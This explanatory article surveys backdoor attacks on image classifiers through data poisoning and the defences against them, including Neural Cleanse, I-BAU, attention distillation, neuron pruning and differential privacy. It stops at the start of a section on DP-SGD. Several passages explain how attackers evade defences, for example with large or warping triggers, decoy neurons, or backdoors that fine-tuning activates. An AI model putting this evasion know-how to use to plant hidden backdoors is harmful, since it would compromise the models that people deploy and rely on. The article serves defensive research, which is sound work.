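# Backdoor defences that need clean data and defences that need only the poisoned training set

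## What can a defender against backdoors have to work with?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017). They built a classifier of US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a certain sticker. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

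An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a finished model, but researchers have paid most attention to data poisoning, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds a small share of the training examples, and the victim unknowingly trains on them. Large training sets are especially vulnerable because their owners pool examples from many sources and rarely look at each one.

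Which defences a defender can use depends first on what the defender has. Clean-set defences repair a suspect model using a clean set, a small collection of examples that the defender trusts to be free of poison, and they cannot run without one. Poisoned-set-only defences train a model on the untrusted data itself and use no trusted examples.

### A worked case

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a typical attack on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The attacker overwrites a 2×2 square of pixels in 2,500 training images with a fixed pattern, the trigger, and changes all their labels to a single class, the target label (here "cat"). The trigger covers four of an image's 1,024 pixels, and the other 47,500 training images are unchanged.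 The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered, is 5%.

The attacker does nothing further, and the victim trains the model in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights to reduce its average error over all 50,000 images. In a stamped picture of a truck relabelled "cat", nothing about the truck helps to predict the label, but the square does, as it does in all 2,500 poisoned images. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason a model learns such a trigger so easily.

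Two numbers describe the result. Write *f* for the trained model, *G* for the operation that adds the trigger to an image, and *t* for the target label. Then, over test images *x* with true labels *y*:

> Clean accuracy = Pr [ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]
>
> Attack success rate (ASR) = Pr [ *f*(*G*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t* ]

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target label, so a defender wants it low. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on this data without any defence. It had a clean accuracy of 94.92% and an ASR of 100%, meaning that it classified all 9,000 of CIFAR-10's non-cat test images as cats when the square was added.

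*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) includes the condition *y* ≠ *t*, but Abbasi and colleagues leave it out of their formula. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to the target class, so a flawless model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% without the condition and 0% with it. Even with the condition, real models with no backdoor can score above zero because they misclassify some images as the target class. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.44% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on unpoisoned data, so differences of that size between defences mean little.

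Researchers can compute ASR because they planted the trigger. A real defender does not know *G* and can measure only clean accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches an agreed level, and the backdoored model reaches it. Measuring accuracy on clean data therefore does little to reveal a backdoor, but a defender can use the data in other ways, such as retraining the model or searching it for a trigger.

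### Five attacks

In the worked case the attacker gave poisoned images a wrong label, which makes it a dirty-label attack. Such images look mislabelled to anyone who checks, and a defender may not need to check many to find some of them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

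A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to training sets that mix real images with generated ones. Clean-label poisoning is harder because the model can learn to recognise a stamped cat from the cat itself and ignore the stamp. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Zeng and colleagues got an attack success rate of 88.12% from a patch with changed labels and 2.60% from a patch with correct labels.

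Five attacks recur in tests of defences, three of them dirty-label.

- **BadNets** stamps the same small patch on every poisoned image and changes the label to the target. It is the attack of the worked case.
- **Blended**, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a faint pattern into the image and changes the label. In their face-recognition tests about 50 poisoned images, added to some 600,000 clean ones, gave an ASR above 90%.
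- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the whole image very slightly along a fixed, smooth warp, and in the usual version the attacker changes the label too. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers.
- **Label-consistent**, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, distorts images of the target class a little so that their natural features become harder to learn, and then adds the trigger. The model leans on the trigger because it is now the easier clue.
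- **Narcissus**, also clean-label, uses a faint pattern that Zeng and colleagues compute so as to make images of the target class look even more typical of it to a model. On CIFAR-10, 25 images out of 50,000 (0.05%) were enough for an ASR of 97.36%, and the attacker needed no training examples from the other nine classes.

The amount of poison used in these attacks affects how far one can trust comparisons between defences. Huang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and 2.5% for the label-consistent attack, which is a quarter of all images in the target class. Narcissus succeeded at a rate of 0.05%, and BadNets nearly did in the experiment with 25 images. A defence tested only at 5% has faced more poison than a careful attacker would use, and more poison is not always harder to defend against, since it also leaves more traces.

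The other is that Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who runs the whole training process and delivers a finished model. Their training included a "noise mode", in which images with random warps keep their correct labels, so that the model responds only to one exact warp. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the attack so that it changed only the data. On CIFAR-10 it still reached an ASR of 98.64%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the original settings failed, and Huang and colleagues had to strengthen the warp and drop the noise mode to reach 96.22%. Their WaNet results on ImageNet are therefore for a cruder attack than the original.

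### Four resources

A defender may have any of four things: the untrusted training set and control of training, the finished model's weights, a clean set, and the ability to alter images before they reach the model at prediction time. Whoever trains a model also has its weights, and whoever has the weights can usually run the model and preprocess its inputs. A defender at any of these levels of access may or may not have a clean set.

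A firm that trains a classifier on images scraped from the web has the poisoned data, full control of training and, afterwards, every other resource except a clean set. Huang and colleagues designed their defence for this position. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same assumptions: the defender sees the entire training set, has no guarantee that any given example is free of poison, and has no independent clean data. If the firm also pays staff to verify a few thousand images, or took some of the pictures itself, it has all four resources and can choose any defence. Checking images by eye catches wrong labels, but it would probably miss a Narcissus image, which has a correct label and only a faint pattern.

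A user who downloads a model from a public repository has the weights but not the training data, which the publisher may withhold for privacy or commercial reasons. The user's options then depend largely on whether they have data of their own. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own labelled scans has both the weights and a clean set. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) assumes a similar setting, in which the defender has received a backdoored model from an untrusted party and holds a small clean part of the training data. A hobbyist who downloads the same model but has no labelled images has only the weights. The repository may offer a validation set, but it comes from the same source as the model, so it may not be clean.

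A clean set is easiest to obtain when the defender outsources training. In one of the two scenarios of Gu and colleagues, a client hires an outside trainer to train a network on a given dataset. If the client collected that dataset carefully, it distrusts only the trainer, and it already has more clean examples than any clean-set defence needs. A company may instead trust the trainer but not the data, as when it uploads scraped data to an online service that fine-tunes a closed model and returns only access to the result. The company can filter the data before training and alter the model's inputs afterwards, but it can't change the training or inspect the weights.

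The customer of a prediction service has the least to work with, because they can only submit an image and receive a label. A customer who also has their own labelled images can use them as a clean set. This helps because several prediction-time detectors, as Nguyen and Tran describe them, locate a suspected trigger and then paste it onto clean images to see whether it changes the predicted label.

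### What five defences require

This section compares five defences. Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), reconstructs a likely trigger for each class from a suspect model. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it needs the model and a clean validation set. Neural Attention Distillation retrains the suspect model on clean images, using a second copy of the model as a guide. DP-SGD, a training method from privacy research, limits each training example's influence and masks it with noise. Du, Jia and Song (2019) used it against backdoors in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. Decoupling-Based Defence, from Huang and colleagues, first learns visual features without using the labels. ShrinkPad shrinks each incoming image slightly and pads it back to its original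 size.

| Defence | Untrusted training set and control of training | Weights of a finished model | Clean set | Control of inputs at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural Attention Distillation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DP-SGD | Yes | No, training produces them | No | No |
| Decoupling-Based Defence | Yes | No, training produces them | No | No |
| Input shrinking | No | No | No | Yes |

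Input shrinking needs neither a clean set nor the training set. Huang and colleagues group it with DP-SGD and their own method as defences with the same requirements, because none of the three needs a clean set, but the other two do need the training set. Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed input shrinking in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), where they describe it as "data-free and model-free" and recommend it to users of other companies' prediction services. The demonstration code in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, applies it to images before they enter an already trained model. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) tests it as a run-time defence. It takes roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, and its results vary a good deal by attack and dataset.

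The defences grouped here differ in practice. Anyone who can run Decoupling-Based Defence on a model for their own use can also shrink its inputs, but a customer of a prediction service can only shrink inputs. Shrinking doesn't change the model's weights, so if the firm later shares the model, the recipient gets the backdoor without the protection. The two training methods, by contrast, aim to produce a model with no working backdoor. Input shrinking is therefore strictly neither a clean-set defence nor a poisoned-set-only defence, although papers usually report its results alongside those of poisoned-set-only defences.

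### Where the research has gone

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% act during it. Under 5% act before training, and under 5% are hybrids that combine stages. Research has concentrated on the defender who receives a finished model and has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. Abad and colleagues think this balance is wrong and call for more work on the earlier stages, where a defender can still stop the backdoor from forming.

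These categories group defences by when they act, so they give less information about what each defence requires. The post-training category includes Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, but also methods that only monitor inputs to a running model. We therefore can't treat the share of papers on post-training defences as the share that need a clean set.

Many methods need clean training data, which Abad and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption in their survey when models circulate among large communities of users, as they do on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They would rather assume that the defender has data that resembles the training set but isn't part of it. They object only to clean samples of the training data itself, and their own threat models still give the defender a clean holdout set that played no part in training. The defender uses this set to measure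 clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies, and they call it a standard assumption. Experiments often do supply clean training data. When Huang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, they gave each a random 5% of the benign training set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. A hospital that had only its own scans would be working with images that match the original training data less well.

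The survey's figures on testing give another reason to treat published results with care. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark of 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the attacks tested most often, and clean-label attacks are rarely included. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. At the AI conferences, about 65% of papers report an ASR but only 48% report clean accuracy, and at the security conferences the figures are 80% and 39%. Most papers also do not discuss what their defence does to a model that had no backdoor, which a defender who only suspects poisoning needs to know.

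## How do defences use a small clean set?

The simplest way to use a clean set is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues to train the suspect model on the trusted images alone, in the hope of removing the backdoor. But clean images contain no trigger, so training on them may not affect the part of the model that responds to one. Other defences try to get around this by using the clean images either to work out what the trigger looks like or to find or correct the parts of the network that carry the backdoor.

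### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why fine-tuning can fail. In many backdoored models, some neurons (the individual units of a network) are active when the trigger is present but dormant on clean images, meaning that their activation, or output, is zero. Dormant neurons do not affect the model's answers on clean images. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so fine-tuning on clean images leaves these neurons' weights unchanged.

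In one set of tests, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on a backdoored speech recogniser only from 77% to 43.5%. On a traffic-sign detector, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR fell from 99.1% to 92.1%. But fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from a face-recognition model.

Other researchers' results vary just as much, probably in large part because of their training settings. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four BadNets models for one pass over a sample of clean images, and the ASR stayed above 93% in all four. Li and colleagues made ten passes over 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, starting at a high learning rate and randomly cropping, flipping and partly blanking out the images. This lowered the ASR of a BadNets model to 17.18%. They suspect that the black borders left by cropping look enough like the trigger to help the model unlearn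 it. When Wu and Wang (2021) doubled the learning rate in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, the ASR of BadNets fell from 11.70% to 2.95%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.48% to 87.23%. Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor if it changes the weights enough, but the model then also forgets other things it learned, and it can't relearn all of them from a small clean set.

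Fine-pruning removes dormant neurons before fine-tuning the model. The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer to see which neurons the normal task needs. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean images drops too far. Fine-tuning on the clean images restores some or all of the lost accuracy.

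Liu and colleagues added the fine-tuning step because they had found a way to defeat pruning alone. An attacker who controls training can delete the dormant neurons first and train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this model removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. But clean images activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning can update their weights. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the speech model's ASR to 2% under the ordinary attack and 0% under the pruning-aware one. They reduced the traffic-sign detector's ASR only to 29% and 37%, respectively.

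### Neural Cleanse: rebuilding the trigger

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so Neural Cleanse reconstructs one. Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut to one class. In the CIFAR-10 example with the 2×2 square, changing four pixels makes the model label any picture "cat", whereas making it label every picture "ship" would require changing much of each one. If one class takes far smaller changes to reach than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target.

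The defender takes each class *t* in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images to it. The change consists of a pattern *Δ*, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a value from 0 (keep the original colour) to 1 (replace it with the pattern's). Applied to an image *x*, they produce

> *x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

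and the search solves

> minimise over *m* and *Δ*: ℓ( *t*, *f*(*x′*) ) + *λ* · |*m*|, for clean images *x*

The loss ℓ is large when the model *f* does not classify *x′* as *t*. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that the candidate trigger still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

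The defender now has one candidate trigger per class and tests whether any of them is abnormally small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median mask size, measure how far each mask lies from it, and take the median of those distances. Each class then gets a score:

> anomaly index = | mask size − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the mask sizes follow a normal distribution, the constant 1.4826 makes the index a count of standard deviations from the median. The defender flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

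Suppose the search on CIFAR-10 gave the mask sizes in this table, which are invented for illustration. The median is 79 and the MAD is 8, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 8 = 11.86.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 75 | 6.32 |
| Airplane | 62 | 17 | 1.43 |
| Ship | 70 | 9 | 0.76 |
| Truck | 75 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Automobile | 78 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Bird | 80 | 1 | 0.08 |
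| Horse | 84 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Deer | 86 | 7 | 0.59 |
| Frog | 91 | 12 | 1.01 |
| Dog | 97 | 18 | 1.52 |

Only "cat" exceeds 2, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with "cat" as its target label.

In the same example, an attacker could escape detection by using a larger trigger or by putting backdoors in more classes. If the trigger were so large that the mask for "cat" measured 60, the index would be only 1.60. If the first five classes in the table each had a separate four-pixel trigger, the median would fall to 42 and the MAD would rise to 38, so all five classes would score 0.67. Wang and colleagues found both limits on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes. The test failed once the trigger grew beyond 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, and it became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors.

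Within those limits it worked well. All six backdoored models in the main experiment had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it wrongly flagged 23. About that many false alarms should be expected, because 2.3% of values in a normal distribution, or 29 out of 1,283, lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. Wang and colleagues don't regard false alarms as a serious problem, since repairing the wrongly flagged classes reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

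To remove the backdoor, the defender takes a sample of clean images, adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, keeps all the labels correct, and trains the model on the whole sample for one pass. The model learns to classify a truck with a square on it as a truck. This reduced the ASR to 6.70% or less on every model. On the traffic-sign model, the ASR fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%, the largest accuracy loss in the experiment.

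The recovered trigger mattered for the four BadNets models, because retraining on clean images alone left their ASR above 93%. The other two models came from the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The search recovered a trigger less than a fifth as large as the real one and in a different part of the image. Retraining with this trigger still worked, but retraining on clean images alone also reduced the ASR to 10.91% and 0%. The Trojan results are therefore weak evidence that a badly recovered trigger is good enough. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that removal becomes much less effective when the recovered trigger differs from the original.

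### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed patch, but WaNet doesn't use one. WaNet shifts an image's existing pixels, which changes the colours differently in every picture, so no single patch has the same effect. Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on WaNet models for four datasets, and it classified every model as clean. On two of the datasets, the WaNet models scored lower than models without a backdoor. For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the search found a large pattern similar to the airplane-like shape it finds in a clean model.

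WaNet needs its noise mode, which adds randomly warped images to the training data, to evade Neural Cleanse. When Nguyen and Tran left these images out, the models learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse then recovered a small pattern of scattered points and flagged the models.

Later attacks have exploited the same gap. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger's opacity. The target class's index stayed below 2 on all six datasets tested, ranging from 0.09 on CIFAR-10 to 1.76 on high-resolution photographs of flowers. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that methods that rebuild a trigger as a fixed pattern of pixels also fail when the trigger is something like a change in the image's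 style.

Neural Cleanse can also fail on ordinary patches. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the defence's search can find a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned, because models without a backdoor have weak spots too. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a real patch. The paper proposes a calibrated search to fix both faults. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found Neural Cleanse's results unstable across trigger sizes, shapes and patterns. The settings therefore need careful tuning for each dataset and model, but a real defender has no known trigger to tune them on.

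Wang and colleagues proposed fixes for some of the harder cases. If several triggers lead to the same class, one run finds only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the attack success rate (ASR) of nine such triggers below 5%. If a backdoor works only on images from one class, the defender can search every pair of source and target classes. If too many classes have backdoors for the outlier test to work, the defender can skip the test and retrain the model against the triggers recovered for all classes. This cut the average ASR to 2.83% on a traffic-sign model with a backdoor for every class. None of these fixes handles a trigger that warps the image, because the defender is still searching for a patch.

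Neural Cleanse is still used to test new attacks. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) adds a term to the objective that penalises ragged masks and so favours compact shapes.

### I-BAU: searching and retraining together

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search for a trigger and the retraining into a single problem. Their method is I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning. It solves

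> minimise over *θ* the maximum over *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *C*, of (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *δ*), *y*<sub>*i*</sub> )

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, the pairs (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) are the *n* clean images and their labels, *L* is the classification loss, and *δ* is a single change added to all the images, no larger than *C*. The inner step finds the change that does the most harm to the model's answers on the clean set. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly in spite of it. The inner step looks for errors of any kind, so the defender doesn't have to try each class as a possible target or decide which class is an outlier.

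Neural Cleanse is a special case in which the defender finds a trigger once and then trains against it. But the most harmful input change shifts as the model's weights are updated, so I-BAU includes an estimate of this shift in each weight update. Alternating between finding the change and training against it, without this estimate, was unreliable. Over 20 runs on a BadNets model, the ASR fell slowly and unevenly and differed widely between runs.

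Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images and a poisoning rate of 20%. Against seven single-target attacks, I-BAU left the attack success rate (ASR) between 3.42% and 18.30%. They treat 10% as the level of random guessing. Against an attack in which one trigger makes the model label each class as the next, I-BAU cut the ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 82.88%. When they planted seven triggers for seven different classes, Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers.

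These figures somewhat overstate I-BAU's performance. For the single-trigger attacks on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues reported its ASR when its accuracy had fallen about as much as the best rival defence's, but a real defender has no such guide for when to stop. The formula also assumes that the trigger is added to the image, whereas WaNet warps the image. Even so, they count WaNet among the eleven attacks on which I-BAU worked.

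### Neural Attention Distillation: learning from a partly repaired copy

Neural Attention Distillation removes a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. The defender copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean set. This copy then serves as the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The original model, the student, trains on the same clean images to classify them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher does.

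To compare the two, Li and colleagues use attention maps. A layer of an image network outputs a stack of *C* grids, or channels, and each channel records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. The attention map collapses the stack into one grid by adding up the squares:

> *A*(*F*) = |*F*<sub>1</sub>|² + |*F*<sub>2</sub>|² + … + |*F*<sub>*C*</sub>|²

If two channels have the values 3 and 1 at some position, the map has the value 10 there. Squaring gives the strongest responses the most weight. The distillation loss for one layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after dividing each by its own length:

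> *L*<sub>NAD</sub> = ‖ *A*(*F*<sub>*T*</sub>) / ‖*A*(*F*<sub>*T*</sub>)‖ − *A*(*F*<sub>*S*</sub>) / ‖*A*(*F*<sub>*S*</sub>)‖ ‖

The division means that the loss compares where the two layers respond and ignores differences in overall strength. The student's total loss, averaged over the clean images, adds these distances to the ordinary classification loss:

> *L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>CE</sub> + *β* · (sum of *L*<sub>NAD</sub> over the chosen layers)

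Li and colleagues compare the maps at three depths of the network. The weight *β* sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

Distillation from a fine-tuned teacher works better than fine-tuning alone, even though the teacher is itself only a fine-tuned model. Under the Trojan attack, fine-tuning left an ASR of 71.76%, while distillation brought it down to 19.63%. Li and colleagues explain this partly by the way the benefits add up. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary features, and the student inherits these changes in addition to what it gains directly from the clean images.

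They also argue that, because an attention map pools all the channels, matching it adjusts backdoor neurons that clean images barely activate and that fine-tuning fails to reach. This can hold only for neurons that respond at least weakly to clean images. A neuron with an output of exactly zero adds nothing to the sum of squares, and the loss produces no gradient to change it.

Pooling the channels into attention maps is clearly important. When Li and colleagues matched the raw channels instead, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. The choice of teacher also matters. Using the backdoored model as the teacher and the fine-tuned one as the student lowered the ASR only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean set removed most of the backdoor, but its low accuracy reduced the student's accuracy too.

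In the main experiment, Li and colleagues gave each defence the same 5% of the clean training data and tested it on six attacks: BadNets, Blended, Trojan, the label-consistent attack, SIG (which adds faint stripes to the image) and Refool (which adds a reflection like that in a window). They ran Refool on GTSRB and the others on CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are percentages.

| ASR after each defence | None | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Attention Distillation |
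|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 19.63 |
| Blended | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 4.04 |
| Label-consistent | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 3.18 |
| Average ASR | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 7.22 |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50 | 80.61 | 80.50 | 80.83 |

Neural Attention Distillation had the lowest ASR of the three defences on every attack and lost no more accuracy than the others. Fine-pruning did poorly partly because Li and colleagues used a small network. Its last convolutional layer had few neurons, so the same neurons probably served both the backdoor and the normal task. On the larger ResNet-18, Wu and Wang used fine-pruning to reduce the ASR of BadNets to 5.34%, but the ASR of Blended was still 65.39%.

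A more serious reservation is that Li and colleagues set *β* separately for each attack, and a real defender doesn't know which attack they face. A larger *β* removes more of the backdoor but reduces accuracy, and at 50,000 the model lost more than half of it. Li and colleagues suggest raising *β* until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. This rule may give worse results than the averages in the table, which come from the values chosen for each attack.

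Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, moving the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that the trigger would barely shift the network's attention. Distillation still kept the ASR below 6%, while fine-tuning left it at 90.77% for the strongest version of the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues had more trouble with the method. In their tests on single-trigger attacks on GTSRB, the ASR fell below 19%, but accuracy also fell in most cases, to as little as 10%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the random mirror-flipping of training images, which is harmless on CIFAR-10 but changes the meaning of many traffic signs. A defender can easily leave out this standard step, but must first notice that it doesn't suit the data.

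### Adversarial Neuron Pruning: testing neurons under stress

Fine-pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images. Wu and Wang look instead for neurons that cause errors when their parameters change slightly. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that most increase the model's errors on clean images. Backdoored models fail under smaller changes than clean models do, and they mostly misclassify images as the target label, even though no image contains the trigger. The changes appear to activate the backdoor neurons.

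Adversarial Neuron Pruning uses this to decide what to remove. Each neuron gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and the defender chooses the values to

> minimise *α* · (loss on clean images) + (1 − *α*) · (highest loss on clean images that changes to the neurons can cause)

The clean images thus show which neurons the normal task needs and which ones are dangerous. The defender then deletes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and does not fine-tune the remaining weights. A few images are enough because the defender learns only one mask value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights.

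With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the label-consistent attack. Accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average. The result depends on how far the method may change the neurons. Against Blended, a single small change left an ASR of 65.19% because it was too weak to expose the backdoor neurons. A larger limit reduced the ASR to 0.46%, but it rose to 31.34% when Wu and Wang searched harder for the worst change within that limit. Under strong enough changes, healthy neurons look dangerous too, and the method can't distinguish them from the backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang suggest that a defender choose such settings by testing them on a known attack such as BadNets. In their tests, a value of *α* chosen this way also worked for Blended.

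### Can a removed backdoor return?

A backdoor can survive a repair even if the ASR is low immediately afterwards. Fine-tuning may weaken the link between the trigger and the target label but leave many of the weights that produce it in place. Training the repaired model on a new task might then strengthen the link again.

Some of the results for Neural Attention Distillation hint at this. In one BadNets run, the ASR was 1.36% after the first pass over the clean images, and accuracy had dropped to 47.25%. After the second pass, accuracy had recovered to 77.91%, but the ASR had risen to 9.81%. It later settled at around 5%. A model with no backdoor and 77.91% accuracy would assign about 2.5% of other classes' images to the target label if it spread its errors evenly. So part of the backdoor seems to have returned as the student regained accuracy, although it trained only on clean images.

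Repeating the distillation up to five times didn't help either, and in some cases raised the ASR by about two percentage points. Li and colleagues suspect that repetition draws the student's attention back to the trigger. They recommend a single round, stopped once accuracy on held-out images no longer improves.

Backdoors may be able to return because they have more than one route through the network. Wang and colleagues found that the 1% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. Yet in the traffic-sign model, they had to delete nearly 30% of that layer's neurons to disable it. A repair that cuts only the main route leaves others that later training could strengthen.

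An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts. They could not rule out that an attacker might find weights from which training on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack on pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use, in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor. A defender who tested such an encoder before fine-tuning it could therefore find nothing.

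One possible repair, from Liu and colleagues, is to add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but they left open how much is necessary. Deleting neurons is more permanent than retraining them because later training can't restore a deleted neuron, though it could still strengthen any remaining pathways that carry the backdoor.

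The defender can also retest the model after each further round of training, but only with a recovered trigger. This may be good enough for patches. As Wang and colleagues pruned their traffic-sign model, the success rates of the recovered and real triggers fell together. But in one of the Trojan models, deleting 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, while the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

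## What do differential privacy and input shrinking achieve without clean data?

A defender without clean images can still train with DP-SGD or shrink each image before the model classifies it, but cannot use defences that fine-tune a suspect model on clean images or search for a trigger with them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation on a dataset. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in the data. If a result would have been almost as likely without someone's record, it reveals little about that person.

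For backdoors, the computation is training and its result is a model. In the definition that Du and colleagues use, a randomised training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if

> Pr [ *M*(*d*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr [ *M*(*d′*) ∈ *S* ] + *δ*

for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models. Researchers call *ε* the privacy budget, and a smaller *ε* means a stronger guarantee. The factor *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is 1.1 when *ε* is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and almost 3,000 when it is 8. The term *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, often 0.00001.

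Let *d′* be a clean training set and *d* the same set with one image poisoned, and let *S* contain every model that classifies a certain triggered truck as a cat. Suppose training on *d′* produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. With *ε* = 1, poisoning the image can raise this rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus *δ*. The limit holds whatever the poisoned image contains, so the defender doesn't have to assume anything about the trigger, which could be a patch, a warp or a faint pattern.

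### How DP-SGD works

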